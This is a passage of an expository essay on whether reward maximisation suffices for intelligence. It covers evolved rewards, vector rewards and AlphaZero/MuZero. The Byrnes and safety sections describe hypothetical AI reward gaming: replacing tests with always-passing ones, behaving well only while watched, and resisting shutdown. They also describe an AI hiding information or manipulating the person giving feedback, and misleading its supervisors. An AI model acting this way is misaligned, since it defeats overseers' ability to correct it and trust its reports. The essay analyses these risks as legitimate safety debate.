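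The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Each life lasted 75,000 steps. The best reward was:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward would give a hungry agent the same number whether or not it was thirsty. The best reward gave a hungry agent 0.04 less when it was also thirsty, although water had no value for fitness in itself. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, but only a fairly narrow range of penalties produced an improvement. When a reward made relief from thirst too attractive, the agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough.

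Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward captures what is common to all environments, while the agent learns what varies. Drinking helps in every environment, so the outer search builds a dislike of thirst into the reward. The water's location changes between environments, so each agent must learn it during its own life.

### Play and exploration

A second experiment, reported in both papers, put two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. An open box had a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. The researchers compared 54,000 rewards. In one version of the experiment, each life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain any fitness during that time.

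The best reward in this version penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 per step in most conditions, but by only 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents that learned from it spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they had already learned to reach and open the boxes, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box led to food.

Agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. Walking to the other box is usually faster.

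Psychologists describe behaviour like opening empty boxes as intrinsically motivated, because the animal seems to do it for its own sake. Singh and colleagues argue that such behaviour differs from eating only in degree. Natural selection can make any activity rewarding if it tends to help an animal reproduce, and play is less directly connected to reproduction than eating is.

In the longer article's other experiment, the obvious reward failed almost completely. A simulated bird lived among three short dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. It could not see the worm until it got there, and whenever it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird planned its moves with a learned model, but the model predicted from the bird's current observation alone, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had found them before.

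Here the candidate rewards combined a payment for eating with a payment for novelty. The novelty payment was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action that the bird had taken on the previous step earned 0, one it had taken two steps earlier earned 0.5, and one it had taken ten steps earlier earned 0.9. The results are averages over 200 lives of 10,000 steps each:

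| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms usually got stuck and ate about one. A bird that moved at random ate more than fifty times as many because it kept moving. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, and led the bird to search the corridors systematically.

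Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' limits. An agent with enough time, a stable world and an adequate description of its situation could learn to maximise fitness from a fitness-based reward alone. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible. Real animals lack this understanding, so they leave more descendants if they also want food and sex.

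### What the experiments mean for the 2021 claim

In a footnote that cites this work, Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal, as long as the designer chose the reward to serve that goal. They also suggest that an intrinsic reward of this kind drives the learning that turns a baby's brain into an adult's. The experiments support this view, since agents achieved the highest fitness when they pursued a reward other than fitness itself.

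The same experiments count against the idea that the choice of reward matters little. In the corridors, that choice made the difference between one worm and 409. A defender can answer that the worlds were tiny and the learners primitive, while the 2021 claim is about powerful learners in rich environments. This is partly right. The novelty reward made up for a faulty model, and a bird that could remember which corridors it had just checked would have needed it less. But Silver and colleagues define an agent as having limited machinery, and some rewards will suit any given limits better than others.

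Finding a suitable reward can also take a lot of computation. If each of the 54,000 candidates in the box experiment received 200 lives of 10,000 steps, the search used 108 billion steps to find a reward for a grid of 36 squares.

The textbook advice is that a reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for a designer relying on intuition. Their best rewards did contain knowledge about how to succeed, such as the value of opening boxes, but that knowledge came from an extensive search.

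Engineers usually have to add such knowledge by hand. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), for example, Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. A player has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond, and the program was rewarded for steps along the way. In each episode, it received +1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also gained or lost tiny amounts of reward as its health rose or fell.

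The program learned to cut down trees and find iron from reward, without being shown how. But people who knew the game chose the list of items to reward. Suppose an untrained agent had one chance in ten of getting each item once it had the one before. With a reward for every item, it would receive its first reward after about ten episodes. With a reward only for the diamond, it would need about a trillion episodes. Hafner and colleagues also kept the agent from gathering logs for ever by rewarding each item only once per episode.

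DreamerV3 is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn a long chain of skills without imitating anyone. It is weaker evidence that a simple reward is enough, because people had worked out the twelve steps to finding a diamond and written them into the reward, rather than rewarding only the diamond.

### Bodies, set points and evolution

Animals have rewards that no engineer wrote, and one family of theories derives them from the needs of the body. In these theories, the body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and energy near set points, and an event is rewarding if it brings the body closer to them. Suppose a squirrel's set point for energy is 100 and a nut provides 20 units. At an energy level of 60, eating the nut reduces the shortfall from 40 to 20, for a reward of 20. At 95, the same nut takes the squirrel to 115, which changes its distance from the set point from 5 to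 15, for a reward of −10.

This explains why food becomes less attractive to an animal that has just eaten, but it explains curiosity less well. Singh and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and even crossed electrified grids to reach them. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed that all such behaviour becomes appealing because animals learn to associate it with relief from hunger, thirst or another bodily need. But children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form such associations. Animals also keep exploring when it brings no such relief, whereas a learned association would fade. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself.

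Reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. Theories of set points derive the reward from the body, but leave the set points to be explained by evolution. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) think that Singh and colleagues' appeal to evolution is closer to biology than an engineer's reward, but that it only moves the problem one level deeper, because natural selection can work only on things that already maintain and copy themselves. It therefore cannot explain how there came to be anything that could succeed or fail at surviving.

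Hamidi and Deacon look for the end of the chain in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. A candle flame is an organised process that uses up the wax that keeps it going, whereas a living thing uses energy to rebuild the conditions it depends on. They favour a theory called autogenesis, which describes how simple chemistry could begin to do this. In its basic model, a group of molecules speed up one another's production, and some of what they produce assembles itself into a container around them. Either process would soon run down alone, but together the container keeps the molecules from drifting apart and the molecules supply material to repair the container. A unit like this can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone having given it a goal.

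If this account is right, it stops the regress for living things, because survival would not be a goal that somebody chose to serve another goal. But it is still far from explaining a squirrel's hunger. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that they have not shown how such a process could start Darwinian selection inside a brain, and they consider their account necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency.

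The 2021 argument about abilities does not depend on where rewards come from, since a hungry squirrel benefits from a good memory however its hunger originated. But "Reward Is Enough" also describes evolution as maximising reproductive success. Hamidi and Deacon reply that organisms only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, and that nothing ranks a grasshopper above or below the grass it eats. If they are right, evolution gave animals their rewards without maximising a reward of its own, so reward maximisation cannot explain where rewards came from.

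Hamidi and Deacon also argue that a machine can hardly have agency of its own if it inherits its reward from an engineer, and that giving it a reward for curiosity only replaces one human-designed objective with another. Sutton has expressed a more relaxed view of where a goal comes from. In a debate that TechTalks quotes, he described the goal of reinforcement learning as maximising "an arbitrary reward signal". More recently, in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he listed having a goal, along with learning and perception, among the things that people have traditionally thought essential to a mind. Under this description, an agent needs some goal, which could come from an engineer as well as from a body.

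### A reward that adapts to the user

Silver and Sutton returned to the choice of reward in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), where they conceded that pursuing one fixed reward does not seem to give people an AI they can steer. Their proposal starts by distinguishing two ways of scoring an agent. Today, a human expert often judges a language model's answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who reads a cake recipe, for example, can only guess how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton would prefer to have someone bake the cake, eat it and report whether it was good. They call this second kind of reward grounded, because it measures what the agent's action caused.

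Silver and Sutton believe that grounded rewards would let an agent discover good ideas that experts underrate. The world supplies many possible reward signals, including exam results, profits, energy consumption, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels, but choosing among them is difficult. They suggest using a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If the user asks to learn Spanish, it might use Spanish exam results.

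The user's feedback then corrects the network. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is the number of steps the user walks each day, in thousands, plus the hours of sleep. The assistant finds it can increase its reward by waking the user for a long walk at four in the morning. When the user complains, the network triples the weight on sleep.

| Routine | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Original reward | Corrected reward |
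|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 10 | 8 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 24 = 34 |
| Walk at four in the morning | 16 | 5 | 16 + 5 = 21 | 16 + 15 = 31 |

After the correction, the assistant does better by letting the user sleep. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, where the top level optimises for the user's feedback and the lower level optimises for measured signals. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of independent learning.

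The arrangement closely resembles the earlier experiments of Singh and colleagues, and one can compare both with evolution:

| Case | What the outer process favours | Reward | What learns from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Survival and reproduction | Food, relief from pain, exploration | An animal during its life |
| Singh and colleagues | Food eaten, or time without hunger | The best of thousands of candidates | A simulated agent |
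| Silver and Sutton | The user's satisfaction | A changing mixture of measured signals | An AI assistant |

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that one may also treat the human feedback as the agent's single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing a more detailed reward for itself. This keeps the proposal within the 2021 hypothesis. It also means that, in practice, the user chooses the reward, a little at a time.

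Silver and Sutton also claim a safety benefit. People often set a goal for someone else and adjust it when they see the person gaming the system or neglecting something important. A user could likewise correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. In the thought experiment about a machine that maximises paperclip production, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it had used up all of the Earth's resources. They add that this does not guarantee perfect alignment between what the machine pursues and what people want. They also acknowledge that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents which learn less from human data may be harder to interpret.

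### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning systems safe motivations, replied at length to Silver and Sutton in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025). He agrees that agents which learn mainly from experience could become extremely capable. His objection concerns the reward, and therefore what such agents would use their abilities for.

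Part of Byrnes's case is a problem called specification gaming, in which an agent earns its reward by doing something its designer did not want. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent ran up a high score by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. A program whose reward depends on passing software tests may replace the tests with ones that always pass. Byrnes thinks that a powerful agent rewarded for its user's fitness could go much further, and might try to force the user to exercise for ever.

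Byrnes argues that letting the user adjust the reward would not help if every available reward has this flaw. He imagines a network that builds the reward from a hundred measured signals and can give each signal any weight. If a powerful agent would do something terrible under every combination of weights, a clever method of choosing the weights makes no difference.

Byrnes also doubts that people could keep correcting such an agent. At present, when a program misbehaves, its developers change the reward or the training environment and try again. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and plan around it. The agent might then behave well while its developers were watching and quietly make itself harder to switch off.

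The fitness assistant shows why an agent might resist correction. Under its original reward, the walk at four in the morning is worth 21 and a normal day is worth 18, so by that standard it would lose 3 points a day by being corrected. An assistant that could foresee this would have a reason to hide the user's tiredness from the network or to talk the user out of complaining.

The version in Silver and Sutton's footnote avoids this conflict. If the user's satisfaction is the agent's only overall reward, the agent should welcome a change that makes the user more satisfied. But, as Byrnes points out in response to the footnote, the agent then has a reason to influence the feedback itself. He writes that it could earn more by pressuring or altering the person who gives the feedback, or by exploiting flaws in how the system measures it. He compares this to a reward that depends on someone pressing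 a red button on the wall. An agent that could see the button would probably come to want it pressed, and would take control of it if it could.

Shorter-term goals might reduce the danger. An assistant that cares only about the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to plan a takeover. But Byrnes points out that it would also lose the ability to make long-term plans, one of the main attractions of Silver and Sutton's proposal.

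Byrnes gives examples but no proof for his claim that every available reward is dangerous, and the claim applies to agents far more capable than a fitness app. Silver and Sutton assume that people will complain in time and that the agent will leave its reward open to change. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a very capable agent would remain correctable, which neither has tested. One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers may have to solve specification gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems, so the solution would arrive along with the danger. Another replied that such fixes tend to work in every case developers try and then fail in more extreme ones.

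Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, partly because some very intelligent and ambitious people also have good values. He believes the human brain learns from reward too, and that part of its reward makes kindness and fitting in feel good in themselves. He writes that nobody yet knows how this part works, so engineers cannot simply copy it.

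## Can one number stand for everything an agent aims at?

The fitness assistant in the previous section got its reward by adding steps, counted in thousands, to hours of sleep. Before it could add them, someone had to decide how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. Any agent with several aims and one reward relies on a decision like this, because the reward is a scalar, a single number. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each aim.

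Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors argue for vector rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough*, their 2022 reply to Silver and colleagues. They accept that intelligence may serve reward, but deny that a single number can account for all of intelligence. Even if it could, they think it would be a dangerous basis for a powerful AI.

### Abilities that involve conflicting aims

Vamplew and his co-authors agree with the 2021 paper that one number is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They disagree about perception, social intelligence, language and generalisation, where they think an agent has to balance conflicting aims.

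In perception, an animal must balance the effort of looking for predators against the risk of misjudging a threat, and the right balance can change during its life. A young animal with sharp eyes may do best to look carefully before deciding whether to flee, while an old one with poor sight may do best to flee at once. In language, a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

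In these examples an agent must weigh many considerations, but they may all serve one goal. The 2021 paper treats an animal's eyes as part of its environment, so a single reward for staying alive could favour looking in youth and fleeing in old age. Keeping a customer's trust can also serve a single goal. Suppose a trader can earn 10 by lying to a customer, who then never returns, or 4 by telling the truth, after which the customer returns three times and the trader earns 4 each time. Honesty brings in 16 in total, so a trader who cares only about income should be honest.

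For social intelligence, the twelve authors rely on game theory. An ordinary game always has at least one Nash equilibrium when each player has a single payoff, but may have none when players have several payoffs each. This mathematical difference does not show which kind of game animals and people are playing.

Their argument about generalisation is stronger. An agent that has learned from one total may not know how to act when the importance of its parts changes. Suppose a driverless car's reward is minus the length of the journey in minutes, minus a charge for each litre of fuel, and the charge then rises from 2 to 8:

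| Route | Minutes | Litres | Total cost at 2 per litre | Total cost at 8 per litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 4 | 38 | 62 |
| Back roads | 40 | 2 | 44 | 56 |

A car that has stored minutes and litres separately can work out at once that it should now take the back roads, but one that has stored only the totals 38 and 44 cannot. A defender can reply that a car with one reward might still learn to predict time and fuel as facts about the roads. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that such an agent could keep its model of the world, but point out that it would still need considerable experience of the new reward before it adapted. This delay matters more for an AI that serves people, whose preferences change, than for a squirrel that always wants to avoid hunger.

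### One brain, several signals

Animals also seem to have several basic drives, including hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. Vamplew and his co-authors argue that no single signal could combine them, partly because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that one reward can represent an animal's goals, but concede that having many drives does not prove it cannot. A formula can combine the drives into one number, and the agent's description of its situation can include how hungry or thirsty it is. The best reward that Satinder Singh and his collaborators found in their grid world assigned one number to each combination of hunger and thirst.

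Vamplew and his co-authors accept that an agent with one reward might develop the separate components for itself. They regard evolution as an example, since selection for reproduction produced animals with many internal reward signals. But they argue that the agent would have to change its own internal structure, and that designers would find it easier to build in several rewards from the start. They acknowledge that this is a practical point and does not count against the hypothesis itself.

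Steven Byrnes gives a clearer reason for using several signals in an earlier post, also called *Reward Is Not Enough*, written soon after the 2021 paper appeared. He imagines designing the brain of a bird that must learn to sing. The brain already has a mechanism that judges how good a song sounds. One part of the brain controls the singing muscles, and another decides whether to practise or look for food.

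The part that produces the song should get more reward when the song is better. The part that allocates time needs the opposite, because a bird that sings badly has more need of practice. Suppose the mechanism scores songs from 0 to 10, and an hour of foraging is worth 5:

| Bird | Song score | Reward for practice if it equals the score | Reward for practice if it equals 10 minus the score |
|---|---|---|---|
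| Poor singer | 2 | 2, so it forages | 8, so it practises |
| Good singer | 9 | 9, so it practises | 1, so it forages |

If a songbird's whole brain receives a reward signal based on how well it sings, a poor singer gives up and a good one keeps practising. If the signal is based on how well the bird uses its time, the bird spends its time sensibly, but the part of its brain that produces the song doesn't learn to sing well. Each part needs its own signal, and Byrnes reports that evolution found this solution.

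He considers several ways to use a single reward signal. Rewarding improvement would discourage a bird that improves slowly, even though it should keep practising. Rewarding the wish to sing well would work only if the bird had that thought and its genes could identify the thought in its brain.

A defender can reply that a bird with a long enough horizon would not need a special reward for practice. If it could foresee that many poor songs now would lead to good ones later, a reward for good songs alone would keep it practising. This is a fair reply for an ideal agent, but a real bird may not be able to plan that far ahead. Like Singh's experiments, the birdsong case shows that the best signals for a limited learner may differ from the goal they serve.

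Byrnes also describes a camper who wakes to see a huge spider running towards him. If one signal adjusted his whole brain to make such bad moments rarer, he might learn to camp elsewhere, but he might also learn not to open his eyes or not to recognise spiders. Byrnes concludes that the parts of a brain that work out what is true should not learn from the main reward. In his view, brains train low-level perception by prediction instead.

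He therefore thinks the 2021 claim is ambiguous. If the reward is reproductive success over many generations, it is trivially true that reward was enough to produce perception and language. If the reward is the signal a brain learns from during one lifetime, he thinks the claim is mostly false, because brains also learn by prediction and from other signals. He allows that Silver and colleagues might call all of this learning a sophisticated form of reinforcement learning, though he did not read the paper that way.

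### Five conditions on a goal

One can also leave brains aside and ask which goals a single number can express. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories and among gambles on them, such as an even chance of one history or another. They prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

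| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Being unable to compare an act of justice with an act of mercy |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | Nuts over berries, berries over seeds, and seeds over nuts |
| Independence | Mixing the same third prospect into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but preferring a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to one for an apple or chocolate |
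| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any gamble that might lead to C, however unlikely C is |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same experience before two histories may weaken the preference between them, by a factor that depends only on that experience, but may not reverse it | Wanting to turn right after a left turn, and left after a right turn |

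The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that one can score every history and rank gambles by their average scores. The reward at each step can then be defined as the change in score, but it may depend on the whole history so far. The fifth condition removes that dependence. The last preference in the table is Alice's task from the two-junction example, which a reward that depends on the history can express.

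Some kinds of caution also break only the fifth condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 by luck and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If it strongly dislikes unpredictable totals, it should choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that it always ends with 1. A reward can express this goal if the description of the agent's situation includes the first result. Silver and colleagues allow the reward to depend on the whole history, so such goals do not count against their claim. A goal that breaks one of the first four conditions is a more serious problem, because including the history does not help.

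### A squirrel with a risk budget

Hamidi and Deacon suggest that animals often need to keep a drive within limits rather than maximise anything, because crossing those limits can kill them. For example, an animal has to gather food while keeping risk low enough to survive.

Suppose a squirrel can forage, which brings 10 units of food and a 0.2 chance of meeting a predator, or hide, which brings no food and no risk. Its goal is to gather as much food as possible while keeping its average risk at or below 0.1. If it forages with probability p, it expects 10p units of food at a risk of 0.2p. The risk limit means p can be at most 0.5, so the best plan is to forage half the time, for an average of 5 units of food.

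If the squirrel has a single reward, equal to its food minus a weight w times its risk, its expected reward is p × (10 − 0.2w).

| Weight on risk | Always hide | Forage half the time | Always forage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

With a low weight the squirrel should always forage, which breaks the budget, and with a high weight it should always hide and go hungry. At a weight of exactly 50, every plan is equally good, so it has no reason to keep to the budget. A cleverer formula would not help, because a coin toss between foraging and hiding always earns the average of their expected rewards, which is never more than the larger one.

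The goal breaks independence. The squirrel prefers always hiding to always foraging, because only hiding is within its budget. But if we mix each plan equally with hiding, the first is still hiding, while the second becomes foraging half the time, which the squirrel prefers. The goal also breaks continuity. Foraging half the time is better than hiding, and hiding is better than always foraging. But any gamble that adds even a small chance of always foraging to the best plan goes over the budget, which makes it worse than hiding. So no gamble between the best and worst plans is exactly as good as hiding.

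Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can rank all policies the same way as a combination of several aims only if that combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. This rules out putting safety strictly ahead of other aims, judging a policy by its worst result on any aim, and maximising one aim subject to a minimum on another. They consider the whole ranking because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

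Zahavy, O'Donoghue, Satinder Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a stationary reward, one that stays the same over time, cannot express a broad class of goals that includes constraints like the squirrel's. A reward that changes can do better. Suppose the weight on risk starts at 49.5, rises by 1 after each day of foraging and falls by 1 after each day of hiding. A squirrel that looks only at today's reward will forage at 49.5 and hide at 50.5, alternating for ever, which keeps it exactly on budget. But the budget is part of the rule that moves the weight, and something other than the squirrel's own pursuit of reward has to apply that rule.

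The squirrel's goal may seem unreasonable, since the squirrel accepts a risk of 0.1 for 5 units of food but would refuse a risk of 0.101 for any amount. Bowling and colleagues note that constrained goals do not always fit their notion of a goal. But Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, observes that the problems people want to solve are often easiest to state with several objectives, some of which set limits. Whether the example refutes the reward hypothesis depends on whether independence is a requirement of rationality or merely a convenient assumption.

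*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* cites a proof by Miura that even vector rewards cannot express some tasks.

### Sutton's null hypothesis

Silver and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They regard learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that scalar reward is the special case, since a single reward is a vector with one component. They are right about the mathematics, because the squirrel's budget cannot be reduced to a fixed weighted sum.

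Richard Sutton defended using a single number in the AIhub interview. He argued that the money, big car, house and good relationships people say they want are all parts of getting reward. People must choose among them, since someone who buys the fancy car may be unable to afford the house, and he described these as choices between strategies for reaching one ultimate goal. He said people are good at trading off a good home life against a good work life, even when the two seem impossible to compare.

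People do choose between work and family, but this is weak evidence that a single number underlies their choices. Someone with one free evening has to do something with it, whether or not they have a common measure for the two. Trading one for the other at a consistent rate would be better evidence. Inconsistent choices would not rule out a single number, because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

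When Sutton considered whether reward might need several dimensions, he answered "Maybe, but maybe not." He said he loved the simplicity of a single number and would keep it as his "null hypothesis", the assumption a researcher holds until the evidence overturns it. He had apparently been firmer before. Vamplew and colleagues recall him telling them after their 2015 talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

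The squirrel example suggests what evidence might count for or against this assumption. If foraging brought 100 units of food instead of 10, at the same risk, a squirrel with a fixed weight of 80 on risk would switch from always hiding to always foraging, since 100 − 16 = 84. A squirrel with a fixed risk budget would still forage half the time. An animal that kept its risk constant however much food it could get would be hard to describe as maximising a sum of food and safety with fixed weights.

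Such a finding would count against the interpretive claim, that one can understand intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward, at least for that animal's attitude to risk. It would matter much less to the necessity claim, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing some reward and does not require every goal to have one. The squirrel needs to find food, notice predators and remember where they hunt, whether it follows a risk budget or maximises a weighted sum. The budget adds a need to vary its behaviour and perhaps to keep track of past risks, but a single reward can require these too, for instance because an animal with a predictable routine is easier to catch.

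### Is a single number safe?

Vamplew and his co-authors also argue that a single number is the wrong choice for a powerful AI, even if it is enough to produce intelligence. They compare the pebble collector to an imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips, and object that Silver and colleagues present the collector's limitless ingenuity as a success. They add that some of the abilities described in the 2021 paper are unwelcome in practice. A household agent that trades solar power with its neighbours might earn more by bluffing, but people would not want it to manipulate the market.

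The risk budget shows what a vector reward could add. Suppose engineers give the pebble collector a penalty of 1,000 for each person it harms. If a quarry would bring in 20,000 pebbles and harm one person, the agent would earn more reward by digging it. Raising the penalty only raises the number of pebbles that would justify the harm. A limit on expected harm would rule out the quarry however many pebbles it contained.

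An agent that kept its aims separate could also explain its choices better. Vamplew and colleagues imagine one reporting that it turned left because, although this took a few seconds longer, it halved the chance of hitting someone. They admit that such agents generally need more computation, and more still as the number of aims grows.

Even if an agent has separate aims, someone still has to choose them, define harm and measure it, and a powerful agent might exploit flaws in the measurement. Byrnes's later objection to Silver and Sutton, that every available signal might be unsafe, would apply to each component of a reward vector.

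In the birdsong post, Byrnes suggests giving different parts of the agent different rewards instead. He imagines an AI that designs solar panels and reports to its human supervisors. If one reward trains the whole system, the part that chooses its words may learn to mislead people whenever this helps the design. He would train that part only to communicate clearly and honestly. He has no detailed plan for doing so, and he warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick one another.

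## Who supplies the environment and the learner's starting equipment?

In "Reward Is Enough" (2021), an agent rewarded with +1 per pebble learns about tides, quarries and people because they are part of its environment and knowing about them brings more pebbles. The reward itself contains no information about these things, so it can be simple only because the environment is complicated. Silver and colleagues list eleven ways in which environments can differ, including whether the agent can see everything, whether it shares its world with other agents, and whether that world is real or simulated, but they do not specify which combination would produce general intelligence.

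Herbert Roitblat raised this objection in his TechTalks essay, arguing that reward by itself is not enough if the environment determines how an agent can earn it. This is a little unfair to the hypothesis, whose formal statement refers to "an agent acting in its environment". But anyone building such an agent would need both an environment and a learner able to make progress in it, and "Reward Is Enough" offers little guidance on either.

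### Brains in different cultures

Silver and colleagues anticipate the question "Which environment?" They accept that experience, such as a person's encounters with teachers, tools and libraries, shapes an agent's abilities. But they think it more profound to ask which objective could give rise to all forms of intelligence. In their view, different environments may lead to different and incomparable kinds of intelligence, but some kind will emerge whatever the environment's details. As evidence, they point out that the human brain develops sophisticated abilities whatever a person's culture or education.

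The evidence is sound, but it comes from a comparison in which a great deal stays the same. Children in different cultures all have a brain that evolution shaped, a human body, and adults who feed them and talk to them. Other comparisons give a different impression:

| Comparison | What differs | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two children in different cultures | Language, schooling, tools | Human brain and body, adults who talk to them | Different skills, all sophisticated |
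| A child and a puppy in one home | Brain and body | Home and family | Only the child learns to talk |
| A child today and a child 10,000 years ago | Knowledge that earlier generations left behind | Human brain and body | Only the modern child can grow up to build rockets |

The child and the puppy show that a rich environment does not produce the same abilities in every learner. The analogy with culture therefore supports the narrower claim that a learner that starts out as capable as a newborn human will cope with many environments.

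In a 2026 interview with Sutton for Sequoia Capital, Alfred Lin remarked that the brain has probably changed little in 10,000 years, while people have accumulated 10,000 years of knowledge. Sutton agreed that it is "fundamentally the same machine". This fits the view in "Reward Is Enough" that environments shape the form intelligence takes. It also means that an engineer who wants an AI that can do physics has to consider its environment, because an equally capable learner might never encounter physics.

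Javed offered better evidence of the brain's robustness. Some people lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and at first cannot walk. Over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. An adult brain can therefore replace a source of information it has relied on since infancy. But Javed was describing a capability he wants AI systems to have and thinks they lack, so the example doesn't show that any powerful learner would do the same.

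The details also mattered to OpenAI's hide-and-seek players, which developed fewer skills when their rooms and objects varied less.

### What AlphaZero started with

The main evidence that one simple reward can produce many skills is AlphaZero, and its developers wrote that it learned "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. They qualified this by explaining that they meant learning without human knowledge or data specific to the game. Roitblat thinks the phrase is misleading even so, and lists what the program received before it played a single game:

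- **The rules.** AlphaZero did not have to find out how pieces move or how a game ends.
- **A representation of the board.** Its neural network took a position as input and produced a probability for each move. It did not have to learn that it was playing a game.
- **A fixed list of moves.** It could not pile up the stones or throw the board on the floor, so it never had to learn not to.
- **Self-play.** The program always had an opponent, and the two sides took turns.
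- **Tree search.** It had a ready-made way of exploring possible continuations, in which each branch is a legal move.

Roitblat concludes that much of AlphaZero's intelligence belongs to the people who reduced a board game to a search through a tree. He adds that there is no evidence the program could learn a different kind of board game, such as Monopoly, where players roll dice and bargain.

AlphaZero's fixed list of moves is less of a problem for the 2021 paper's claim than its copy of the rules. The paper counts an agent's senses and possible actions as part of its environment, so by that definition the list of moves is no more a gift of knowledge than a squirrel's muscles are. But AlphaZero also used its copy of the rules for planning, as if a squirrel were born with a perfect simulation of the forest and could try out each jump there before making it.

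DeepMind removed that advantage in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero published in 2020. MuZero searched using a model of the game that it had learned itself, whereas AlphaZero had used the true rules. Given a position and a possible move, the model predicted the immediate reward, the moves worth considering next and the likely final result, but it did not have to predict what the board would look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method learned to play Atari video games.

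| Starting equipment | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for use in planning | Supplied | Learned as a model |
| Input in a convenient form | Supplied | Supplied |
| List of possible moves | Supplied | Supplied |
| Opponent in board games | Self-play | Self-play |
| Method of search | Supplied | Supplied |

The game still enforced the rules on MuZero, but the physical world does the same to a squirrel, so MuZero is a valid reply to Roitblat's objection about the rules, which were the most specific knowledge on his list. He also objected more broadly that a general intelligence must work out for itself how to represent a problem, and MuZero only partly does this. It learned an internal representation, but people had decided what counted as an observation, a move and a finished game.

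Sutton set an even higher standard in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said the field had no system that learns a model and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. MuZero appears to be one. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models that use "self-discovered abstractions", such as the private vocabulary an elite athlete develops for parts of a movement. MuZero's model advanced one move at a time, so it does not meet this condition.

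### Can reward create new behaviour?

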